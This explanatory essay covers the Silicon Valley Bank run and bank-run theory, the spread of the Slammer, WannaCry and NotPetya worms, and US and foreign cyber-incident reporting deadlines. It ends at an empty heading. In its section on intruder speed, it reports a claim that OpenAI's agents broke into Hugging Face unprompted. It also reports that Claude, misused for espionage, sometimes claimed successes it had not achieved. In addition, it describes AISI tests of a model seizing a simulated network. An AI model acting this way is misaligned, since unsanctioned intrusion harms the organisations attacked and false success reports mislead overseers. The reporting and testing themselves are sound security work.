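A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and puts most of the money into loans and bonds that pay it back over years. This normally works because few customers need their money on the same day. But a bank can't repay everyone at once without selling assets quickly, usually at a loss. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that this weakness can cause a run even on a bank with sound assets.

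Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000. The bank has $20,000 in cash and loans that will repay $90,000 in a year, so it can cover what it owes. Twenty depositors need their money now. The other 80 can wait, and the bank has promised them $1,100 each if they do. If the bank has to sell loans today, it gets only two-thirds of what they would have repaid, so raising $1,000 costs it $1,500 of next year's income. If w people withdraw, where w is at least 20, the amount left for each person who waits is

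(90,000 − 1,500 × (w − 20)) / (100 − w)

up to the promised $1,100.

| People who withdraw now | What each person who waits receives |
|---|---|
| 20 | $1,100 |
| 30 | $1,071 |
| 40 | $1,000 |
| 60 | $750 |
| 80 | Nothing |

A depositor does better by waiting only if fewer than 40 people withdraw, so each should wait if they expect the others to stay calm and withdraw if they expect a run. Either expectation comes true if enough people share it, even though the bank's loans are equally good in both cases. In Diamond and Dybvig's own model, the bank falls short because it promises people who withdraw early part of a return that it earns only if it holds its investments to maturity. Losing money on hurried sales has the same effect.

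### Two promises made in advance

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. If the government guarantees all 80 patient depositors their money, they can wait safely whatever the others do. The bank then doesn't need to sell loans at a loss, and in the model the government never has to pay. The guarantee is a pre-commitment rule that works by changing what depositors expect, so they have to know about it before they panic.

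The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits only up to $250,000 per depositor, per type of account, at each bank. A start-up with $10 million in one account would have had 97.5% of it uninsured. At the end of 2022, 93.8% of SVB's deposits were above the limit. Insurance also gives customers less reason to check whether their bank is well run, which leaves more of that work to supervisors.

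The other promise is to suspend withdrawals. If the bank in the example announces that it will pay the first 20 people and then stop until its loans are repaid, the other 80 know that it will never sell loans at a loss, so they can wait. This fails when the bank doesn't know how many people really need cash. If the number is 30, ten of them can't pay their rent or their staff, even though the bank is solvent. Customers who suspect that a suspension is coming may also hurry to withdraw first. A pause alone also does little to make staying more attractive, because a dollar on deposit is still a claim to one dollar, while a stock can reopen after a halt at a price low enough to attract buyers.

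SVB was weaker than the bank in the example. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let it record bonds at cost if it meant to hold them to maturity, so it listed these at $91.3 billion although their market value was $76.2 billion. Recording that $15.1 billion loss would have used up nearly all of its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. Scott and Kortje call SVB solvent, and on those figures it was, but by less than $1 billion on assets of $212 billion. Its customers had reason to fear the bank's losses as well as one another's withdrawals.

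### From the announcement to the closure

On the evening of Wednesday, 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. The rating agency Moody's downgraded SVB's parent company the same evening. The next day the company's shares fell by 60%. Venture capital firms told the companies they had funded to move their money, and founders spread the news in group chats.

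Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion within eight hours, according to California's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI 2023). ACA International, a trade association, reports that the regulator found SVB had enough cash, and assets it could quickly turn into cash, to cover $16 billion of withdrawals in a day. At the average pace of $5.25 billion an hour, that would have lasted about three hours.

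SVB then needed a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends against collateral to a solvent bank that is short of cash. The Fed makes these loans through its discount window. At the end of 2022, SVB had only enough collateral there to borrow $5.3 billion, about an hour's withdrawals during the run. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* describes SVB's attempts to borrow more.

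| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, late morning | Withdrawals accelerate |
| About noon | The Fed's Board of Governors reportedly learns of the run |
| Midday | SVB asks the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco for $20 billion |
| Afternoon | SVB tries two ways of moving $20 billion of collateral to the Fed |
| 4 p.m. | The Fed's deadline for transfers passes |
| Close of business | SVB is overdrawn by $958 million |
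| 10 March, morning | One $20 billion transfer reaches the Fed |
| 8:15 a.m. | California closes SVB before it opens |

The home loan bank, a government-sponsored lender that supports mortgages, has to borrow money before it can lend it. SVB asked too late in the day for that and turned down a smaller loan. It then asked the home loan bank to send collateral to the Fed, but the home loan bank's staff first had to calculate how much collateral to keep against SVB's existing debts. BNY Mellon, which held bonds for SVB, agreed to work past its own cutoff. But the Fed required a test transfer first and did not extend its 4 p.m. deadline.

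DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) describes SVB as financially sound before 9 March and insolvent on 10 March. Here "insolvent" means unable to pay debts as they fall due, which can happen to a bank whose assets still exceed its debts.

The $20 billion would have covered Thursday's overdraft many times over but only a fifth of the $100 billion that SVB expected customers to withdraw on Friday. The Fed concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, though it might have made the failure more orderly. Scott and Kortje are more hopeful about emergency lending. They estimate that SVB needed a loan of about $101 billion on Friday and argue that it had good assets to borrow against, especially if the Fed had valued them more generously. Its long-term bonds and customer loans were together worth about $150 billion at the end of 2022, though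 some already backed other debts.

Such a loan was conceivable, but moving even $20 billion of collateral had taken until the next morning. A public promise of support on Thursday might have mattered more than the transfer, because customers who believed SVB could pay would have had less reason to leave. Signature's experience is a reason for caution about this. The Fed extended its transfer hours for Signature and lent it money, but by Sunday afternoon the bank had $7.9 billion of withdrawal requests and only $3 billion to meet them, and New York's regulator closed it that day.

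### Why the money left so quickly

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) compares the most severe American runs since 1984. Silvergate and Signature both had many customers in the cryptocurrency business.

| Bank and start of the run | Share of deposits insured | Share withdrawn | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
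| Washington Mutual, September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 16 days |
| Wachovia, September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate, late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly 7 days or less |
| SVB, 9 March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more expected | 1 day, with the rest due the next |
| Signature, 10 March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more expected | 1 day, with the rest due the next |
| First Republic, 10 March 2023 | 32% | 57% | About 7 to 14 days |

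SVB's customers withdrew money about six times as fast per business day as Continental's and 30 times as fast as Washington Mutual's. California's regulator attributed much of the speed to social media and digital banking. The St. Louis Fed doubts that technology made that much difference. Big companies could already move money electronically in the late 1970s, and an FDIC official described the run on Continental as an electronic one. Smartphones and online banking probably let smaller customers withdraw their money a few hours or a day or two sooner, but the largest depositors withdrew most of the money in all these runs.

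The St. Louis Fed puts more weight on the ties between customers. Continental's depositors came from many industries, while SVB's depositors had investors in common and talked to one another, so a small number of people could move a lot of money. SVB's ten largest depositors held an average of $1.3 billion each, and the run on Signature consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals.

This persuasively explains why SVB's customers all wanted to leave at once. But social media may have strengthened the same ties, so the two explanations partly overlap. A delay of "a few hours or a day" could also have mattered, because SVB's collateral reached the Fed too late by about that much. One more day would have brought the run to a weekend, when the bank and its regulators could have moved assets or looked for a buyer.

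### What supervisors had recorded, and when

The Fed supervised SVB together with California's regulator. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, formal notices of problems that it had to fix. That was about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve lists them all in its review, and these are some of the most relevant:

| Date | Weakness | Time open when SVB failed |
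|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, including poor stress tests and plans for emergency funding | 16 months |
| 31 May 2022 | Three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 9 months |
| 15 November 2022 | Unreliable models of the risk from interest rates | Almost 4 months |

Two of the liquidity findings belonged to a category called "matters requiring immediate attention".

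Other warnings did not lead to a formal finding at the time. SVB had exceeded its own limits for interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2020 and 2021, examiners noted deficiencies in how it managed that risk but gave only informal advice. They rated its liquidity "strong" until 2021. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and its managers responded partly by switching to less cautious assumptions.

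Supervisors first downgraded SVB in August 2022. They then began drafting an agreement requiring it to improve, but had not finished it more than seven months later. On 1 December they warned senior Fed officials that liquidity was SVB's greatest exposure in a recession. In mid-February 2023, about three weeks before the run, a briefing for the Board named SVB as a bank with serious risks. Customers knew none of this, because the supervisors' findings remained confidential until after the failure (Saphir, 2023, *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors*).

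The Federal Reserve called its approach "too deliberative" and too dependent on consensus. It also blamed a 2018 law and the looser rules that followed, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* disputes the emphasis on deregulation and points instead to inflation and the Fed's interest-rate rises.

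More supervision of the same kind might not have helped. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that examiners needed to focus on the core financial risks rather than simply become tougher. The list of findings supports this, since only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates and many of the others dealt with matters such as computer access and data protection.

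### Whether the run was too fast or the supervision too slow

On the day of the run, the Fed's Board reportedly had about four hours between learning of it and the Fed's own transfer deadline, while customers were withdrawing billions of dollars an hour. No examiner could have repaired SVB's finances that afternoon. On this reading, the remedy is to place enough collateral at the Fed, test the transfer and settle how much the Fed will lend before a run begins. SVB had not tested its ability to borrow from the discount window in 2022.

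But supervisors had recorded SVB's liquidity problems 16 months before the run, and had noticed its interest-rate problem even earlier. The best time to act on the interest-rate problem was before rates rose, when SVB could still have limited its losses cheaply. Supervisors issued a formal finding on it in November 2022, but by then SVB's bonds had lost value that better models could not have restored.

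The years of slow supervision of SVB seem to have mattered more than the final day. First Republic provides some evidence for this, because it had the time that SVB lacked. It borrowed up to $109 billion from the discount window, and eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it on 16 March. It still failed on 1 May, partly because it was paying more interest on its emergency loans than it earned on its assets. The extra weeks did let regulators arrange a sale to JPMorgan Chase. SVB would probably have failed in a slower run too, though perhaps with less disruption.

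The Federal Reserve (2023) limited its review to the period up to 8 March, so the review examines the supervisors but not the Fed's handling of the collateral transfers. Scott and Kortje call for a full forensic investigation that would cover the run itself.

### The weekend guarantee and the new loans

On Sunday, 12 March, the authorities promised that depositors at SVB and Signature would have access to all their money, including uninsured deposits. US law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank at the lowest cost to its insurance fund, which would have ruled this out. An exception for risks to the whole financial system requires a two-thirds vote of both the Fed and FDIC boards, and a decision by the Treasury secretary in consultation with the president. The authorities completed these steps in a weekend. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2023) notes that regulators had not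 used the exception since the crisis of 2008–2009.

The Fed also created the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year. It valued their bonds at face value instead of the lower market price, so banks could raise cash without selling at a loss. According to Wolf Street's blog post *Fed Loaned $160 Billion to Banks and $142 billion to FDIC* (2023), banks borrowed $12 billion from the program in its first week, while loans from the discount window, an older Fed facility, rose by $148 billion. Most of the immediate cash therefore came from the discount window, but the new program may still have reassured depositors at banks that didn't borrow from it.

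These measures did not stop every run. The guarantee covered only the two banks that had already failed, and First Republic's deposits fell from $176 billion at the end of 2022 to $74 billion by the end of March. The Richmond Fed reports that money moved mainly to larger institutions. No other large bank failed in the crisis after First Republic, but the guarantee and the loans came on the same day, so it is hard to say which helped more. The three failures cost the FDIC's insurance fund about $38.3 billion.

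A guarantee invented during a crisis may lead large depositors to expect a rescue in the next one and to take less care in choosing a bank. But no law promises them a rescue, so they still have a reason to run if they begin to doubt that it will come.

### Changes since the failure

California's regulator promised better and faster ways of making banks fix problems, closer scrutiny of uninsured deposits, and more staff to oversee banks that grow quickly, according to the Times of San Diego. It also planned to discuss with banks how they monitor social media.

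In 2023 the Fed proposed a capital rule that would have ended the option SVB used to exclude unrealised gains and losses on bonds it might sell from its regulatory capital. Including them, as the rules before 2019 required, would have reduced SVB's capital at the end of 2022 by $1.9 billion. When Scott and Kortje wrote in 2025, the Fed had not put the change into effect and the deposit insurance limit was still $250,000. They were also still recommending longer hours for collateral transfers, instant transfers, and better coordination between the Fed's Board and its regional banks.

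A stricter liquidity rule could also have limits. If regulators had not loosened the rules in 2019, SVB would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress. The Fed calculates that SVB would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, and would have had to respond. But a bank with enough liquid assets for a month of ordinary stress may still run out in a day if its customers withdraw their money at the same time.

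### A simulation of runs by learning algorithms

If software decides whether to withdraw money, the outcome may depend on how that software learns. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with simulated investors in a mutual fund. These investors face a choice like that of a bank's depositors, because early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss. The European Central Bank published the article, but the views are the researchers' own.

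Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, give the details. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 decide whether to take out $1 now or stay. If W of them leave, each person who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the economy. With θ at 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody else leaves but only about 79 cents if the other 29 do. Everyone should leave when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.77. In between, theory allows either a full run or none, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

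The researchers tested two kinds of software. The first, Q-learning, tries both actions many times, keeps a score for each, and increasingly picks the higher one. After each attempt,

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff

These programs learned to act together. When the researchers added a risk that the fund would default and pay nothing, all the programs withdrew, even when the economy was strong and staying would have paid more on average.

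Suppose staying pays $2 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, and the program's score for staying has settled at the average of 1.6. Five defaults in a row reduce the score to about 0.94, below the certain $1 from leaving. The program then mostly leaves, so it rarely gets the good results that would correct its mistake. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves as well. A default also hits everyone who stayed, so their scores fall together.

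The second kind of software was a large language model, DeepSeek's R1, which read a description of the choice and reasoned about it. Default risk made little difference to its decisions. But in the middle range, copies of the model with the same instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. They agreed more when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy.

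The experiment tests whether investors leave, not how quickly, and it uses one language model in a simplified fund without insurance. It is relevant to SVB mainly because customers who behave alike can make a run worse, and copies of one learning program might behave more alike than the clients of a few venture capital firms. Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers may help limit such withdrawals. At a bank, a circuit breaker would suspend withdrawals, leaving some customers unable to pay their staff.

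## Malware that spreads faster than responders can act

During the run on Silicon Valley Bank, officials had a few hours to act. Malware, software written to damage or break into computers, can finish spreading before anyone knows it exists. The worms Slammer (2003), WannaCry (2017) and NotPetya (2017) all exploited flaws that Microsoft had corrected months earlier with patches, which computer owners have to install. Once each worm began to spread, people had only minutes or hours to stop it.

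### Slammer's first three minutes

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began infecting computers that ran Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated its growth from the traffic that reached monitored parts of the Internet, including an unused network in Wisconsin. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Infections by an earlier worm, Code-Red, had doubled about every 37 minutes.

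For a worm that starts on one machine and keeps doubling, the formula for exponential growth gives these times:

| Infected machines | At Slammer's early pace | At Code-Red's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 min 25 s | 6 h 9 min |
| 10,000 | 1 min 53 s | 8 h 12 min |
| 75,000 | 2 min 18 s | About 10 h |

A defender prepared to lose 10,000 machines instead of 1,000 would have gained only 28 seconds.

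The real worm was somewhat slower than the table suggests. After about three minutes, its copies were sending so much traffic that they competed with one another for network capacity, and many of the machines they reached already had the worm. It still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At least 75,000 machines were infected, and probably more, because errors in the worm's code kept some copies from contacting the monitored networks.

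Slammer carried no instructions to destroy data, but its traffic alone caused cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble at an emergency call centre in Washington state. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that many sites began to block the traffic within an hour, even though it was a Saturday. The traffic was unusually easy to recognise and block without disturbing anything important. Blocking it freed the networks but came too late to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm.

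### The domain name that disarmed WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware that spread from machine to machine on its own, encrypting victims' files and demanding payment to unlock them. On 12 May 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. By its own estimate, the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

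The WannaCry outbreak began at about 9 a.m. British time. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and took over coordination at 6:45 p.m. It had never rehearsed for a national cyber attack, and local staff reported the problem to various bodies, including the police. Many staff couldn't use email because the malware had infected their systems or they had shut those systems down as a precaution.

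By then Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, had probably already stopped the encryption. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), which he published under the name MalwareTech, describes what he did. He came back from lunch at about 2:30 p.m., obtained a copy of the program and saw that it tried to reach an Internet domain name that nobody owned. He registered the name, as he routinely did in such cases, so that infected machines would contact his server and he could count them.

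WannaCry tried to contact the domain before encrypting a computer's files, and exited if it got an answer. Hutchins suspected that its developers added this check to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer every request, even to domains that don't exist. Once he owned the domain, every infected machine that could reach it got an answer.

Hutchins didn't know for hours that registering the domain had stopped the encryption. After 6:23 p.m. a colleague told him, wrongly, that it had set the encryption off. He then ran the program with the domain reachable and again with it blocked, and it encrypted his test files only when the domain was blocked. The National Audit Office says the encryption was stopped in the evening, but his account points to the afternoon.

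People soon called the domain a kill switch, and it worked like one, but nobody had decided to use it. It did not recover files that WannaCry had already locked, and it worked against only one version. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that by 15 May a new version was using a different domain, which the security vendor Check Point registered. Hutchins first wrote that he had prevented the spread. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he writes more precisely that the domain stopped the ransomware from locking computers, but that the worm is still circulating nine years later.

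### NotPetya's losses

NotPetya began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, and looked like ransomware but left computers inoperable. It reached the drug maker Merck through Ukrainian accounting software. BTW Media's *Merck and NotPetya* reports, citing a court opinion, that it infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. Shutting down the company's entire network after five minutes would have saved about half of those machines.

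Merck first estimated its damage from NotPetya at $870 million, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the combined loss of three victims at nearly $1 billion, and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reports worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion. Much of the cost fell on companies that the malware had not infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the disruption spread from infected firms to their customers and amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

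These losses kept growing after the malware had finished spreading, so slow human work still made a difference. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its most important medical computer systems for about a week and its administrative ones for almost a month. The shipping company Maersk recovered with the help of a single surviving backup in Ghana, according to SmarterMSP, a security vendor's blog. A power cut had happened to take that backup offline before the attack, which protected its data from malware that spread too fast for anyone to stop.

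### Patches released beforehand

A worm that depends on a flaw can't infect a machine once a patch has removed that flaw, however fast the worm spreads. In July 2002, six months before the Slammer outbreak, a researcher found the flaw that the worm would use, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Slammer couldn't infect databases whose owners had installed the patch, although its traffic could still overload their networks.

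Patching also slows a worm, because a larger share of its attempts to spread fail. In the standard epidemic model, patching half of the vulnerable machines doubles the time it takes for the number of infections to double. For Slammer, that time would have been 17 seconds instead of 8.5, which would still have left administrators no time to protect the unpatched machines.

Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had Windows systems that were unpatched or no longer supported by Microsoft. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have patched them without replacing them. NHS Digital, the service's national technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organisations to install the patch, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they did. NHS Digital had also inspected 88 trusts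 before the attack and failed all of them, but it had no power to make them improve. Like Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, NHS Digital found the weakness in time but did not get it fixed.

Patching did not fully protect machines against NotPetya. Months before the attack, Microsoft had fixed one of the flaws NotPetya used. But SmarterMSP explains that the malware could also use passwords left in a computer's memory, so one unpatched machine could endanger patched ones. To contain this kind of malware, an organisation has to limit which machines can connect to one another and what each password gives access to, as well as patching.

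### Criminal charges years later

The United States filed a criminal complaint over WannaCry on 8 June 2018, almost 13 months after the outbreak, and made it public that September. The Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* names Park Jin Hyok, who allegedly belonged to a hacking team sponsored by North Korea. The department's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted* describes a later case against Park and two others. For NotPetya, a grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, on 15 October 2020, more than three years after the attack. No trial has tested these allegations. When Moore and colleagues published their study of Slammer in 2003, no one had identified its author, and they had found almost no clues to the author's identity.

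The charges could not undo the damage, and victims are unlikely to collect compensation from foreign intelligence officers. They also came too late to deter further attacks. The NotPetya indictment alleges that the same group went on to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics, and Georgian websites and companies in 2019, all before the grand jury acted. Investigation helped victims sooner than prosecution did. While the WannaCry inquiry was still under way, the FBI told victims how the hackers had targeted them, so that they could repair the damage and prevent further intrusions.

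### When the defence does the damage

Automatic defences, which Moore and colleagues again recommended after Slammer, can themselves disrupt many machines very quickly. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's protective software crashed Windows computers around the world, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but many of the crashed machines could not start properly to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, which took days in some organisations.

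The software crashed before it could judge whether anything was an attack, so this wasn't a false alarm. The failure came from sending the same change to so many machines before anyone had seen it fail on a few. Releasing updates in stages reduces that risk, but each stage adds a delay. An hour's trial on a small group is reasonable for most updates, but it would have made an update against Slammer arrive too late.

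It is safer to automate small actions that are easy to reverse. MalwareTech argues that when an alert is rarely wrong, security software should immediately disconnect the machine concerned and lock the user's account, because staff can restore both later but "can't un-ransom a network". Suppose, as an invented example, that a needless disconnection costs $100 in lost work and a missed intrusion costs $1 million. If p is the chance that the alert is real, disconnecting is worthwhile when

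p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 100

which holds whenever p is above about one in 10,000. The sum changes if the machine runs an operating theatre, or if one alert disconnects thousands of computers at once. CrowdStrike's update was costly for both reasons, and because it was so hard to reverse.

### How fast intruders move now

The most damaging intrusions into companies usually spread more slowly than worms, because a person directs them after the initial break-in. The best-known measurements of their speed come from CrowdStrike, a security vendor, including an average of 29 minutes before an intruder moves to a second system. Marcus Hutchins of MalwareTech cites another CrowdStrike figure, that data theft can begin within four minutes. CrowdStrike measures what its own products record, and it profits when customers worry about speed. Hutchins looked for reliable comparisons of AI-run and human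 intrusions and found none.

He accepts the 29-minute average but rejects AI as the explanation. CrowdStrike's averages had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT made generative AI widely available in late 2022. He also rejects the usual remedy of AI that assesses alerts faster, because agreeing on a response and carrying it out can take days in a large organisation. Even if software assesses an alert instantly, a response that takes 30 minutes to carry out is too late to stop the average intruder from moving to other systems.

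flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with his advice but objects that he trusts CrowdStrike's times while dismissing its finding, from the same data, that attacks by AI-using groups rose 89%. That is a fair criticism. His point about the stages of a response doesn't depend on CrowdStrike's exact figures, though, and it matches what happened at Knight Capital, where staff saw the problem at once and still took 45 minutes to stop it.

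The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides evidence from outside the industry, though about ability rather than speed. It tested Anthropic's model Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. MalwareTech reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI published no timings. Hutchins sees the seven failures as a reason for calm, and estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire people instead.

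The failures are less reassuring if an attacker can try again. With a success rate of three in ten, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, although the chance of success against a defended network could be far lower. AISI also found that the model's performance improved with more computation and showed no sign of levelling off. Developers have since released newer models.

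The number of attackers already using AI this way is disputed. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) claimed that AI agents were automating operations "at machine speed and global scale" and sometimes surpassed elite human hackers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against companies and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude sometimes reported successes it had not achieved. Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product, and outsiders have had little means of checking its account.

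Hutchins still considered such attacks extremely rare in September 2026. He is probably right about ordinary criminals, who can buy cheaper tools that already work. But his argument depends on criminals choosing the attack, so it doesn't cover cases like that July's, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal choosing it.

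## Legal deadlines for reporting cyber incidents

Intruders often use the same methods on many targets, so a company that finds an intruder in its network can help others by reporting what it saw. Many governments require such reports within a fixed time. The broadest American law of this kind is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of March 2022, which is meant to cover organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and finance. They will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. More than four and a half years after CIRCIA became law, nobody has to comply, because the duty begins only when CISA's rule takes effect.

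### The main deadlines

CIRCIA's deadlines appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The SEC has a separate rule for public companies, which applies to material incidents, meaning those important to a reasonable investor. *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a note from the law firm Hunton, explains this rule.

| Duty | The clock starts when | Time allowed | Recipient | Enforcement |
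|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA incident report | The organisation reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA | Subpoena, then court action |
| CIRCIA ransom report | The organisation pays a ransom | 24 hours | CISA | Subpoena, then court action |
| CIRCIA update | Substantial new or different information becomes available | "Promptly" | CISA | Subpoena, then court action |
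| SEC disclosure | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing | SEC enforcement action |

Four other sets of rules allow less time than CIRCIA for a first notice, and they start the clock at different points.

| Rule | The clock starts when | Recipient | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies' rule | The bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | Its federal regulator | Action by that regulator |
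| NIS2, an EU directive for important services such as energy and transport | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | A national cyber authority or response team | Fines that can rise with worldwide turnover |
| DORA, an EU regulation for financial firms | The firm classifies the incident as major, with an outer limit that runs from when it became aware | Its financial supervisor | Penalties that each member state sets |
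| India's cyber reporting directions | The organisation notices the incident or hears of it from someone else | CERT-In, the national response team | Fine or imprisonment |

Both EU rules divide the duty into a brief first notice, a fuller report and a final one.

CIRCIA sets no fine for a late report. If CISA suspects that an organisation has failed to report an incident, it can ask the organisation for information. If it has no adequate answer after 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena under the U.S. Code, which is a legal order to hand over the information. If the organisation does not comply, the Attorney General can sue, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt. CISA needs a reason for suspicion, such as a press report, before it can use these powers, and it may have none if nobody reports the intrusion. The powers exclude state and local governments, so CISA could not subpoena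 a city-run water utility.

### Why the trigger matters more than the hours

Suppose a company's staff notice something odd at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and by 3 p.m. they reasonably believe an intruder has broken in. Investigators confirm it after ten days, and after three weeks the company decides the incident is material. The table shows when a report would be due, counting from the first odd signal.

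| Trigger | Due with a 24-hour limit | Due with a 72-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| First odd signal | 1 day | 3 days |
| Reasonable belief | 1 day 6 hours | 3 days 6 hours |
| Confirmation | 11 days | 13 days |
| Finding of materiality | 22 days | 24 days |

A 24-hour limit that runs from confirmation produces a report more than a week later than CIRCIA's 72-hour limit, which runs from reasonable belief. Waiting for confirmation starts the clock almost ten days later, while the shorter limit saves only two days.

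Summaries of these laws are often imprecise about when the deadline starts to run. The R Street Institute (2022), a think tank, listed CIRCIA's deadline as 72 hours from discovery, although the law counts from when the organization reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred. The difference is only six hours in the example, but it could be much longer if the first signals are ambiguous.

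Companies asked CISA to count the reporting deadline from when they confirmed an incident. CISA rejected this in its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), which counts it from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. CISA considers this a much lower standard than confirmation, and expects technical staff to reach it after a preliminary check that usually takes hours, without waiting for executives. It declined to define "reasonable belief" precisely, because the right moment depends on the facts. For example, a company that finds its computers locked and a ransom demand on the screen has a reasonable belief immediately.

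The start of the ransom deadline is harder to dispute. Under CISA's proposal, the clock starts when the victim sends the money, even if it goes to an intermediary first. If an intermediary pays with its own funds on the victim's behalf, the clock starts when the intermediary pays.

The SEC's trigger gives companies the most control. They must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay", but they have no fixed number of days to decide, so a company that decides slowly has longer to report. Many companies disclose incidents before making that decision. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), another law firm's note, counted 41 companies that disclosed a new incident between April 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 15 used the form item for material incidents, which carries the four-day deadline, and 26 used an item for miscellaneous events. Gerding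 (2024), then a senior SEC official, pointed out that a company that uses the miscellaneous item before deciding whether an incident is material must still make that decision.

### CISA's own missed deadlines

CIRCIA also set deadlines for CISA. The agency had until 15 March 2024 to publish a proposed rule, which appeared in the Federal Register on 4 April. The final rule was due 18 months later, on 4 October 2025. CISA missed that date and then its own target of September 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes some of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Companies had also objected to the rule's scope and cost.

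CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Such reviews have often taken only a few weeks, according to Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The final text is not yet public and could differ from the 2024 proposal on who must report and what counts as a serious incident.

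Congress gave CISA a deadline but no default rule that would take effect if the agency missed it. CISA's delay therefore left the reporting duty without force for more than a year past the date Congress had chosen. Kornbluh recommends this kind of default rule as a safeguard in AI regulation.

### Whom a report can still help

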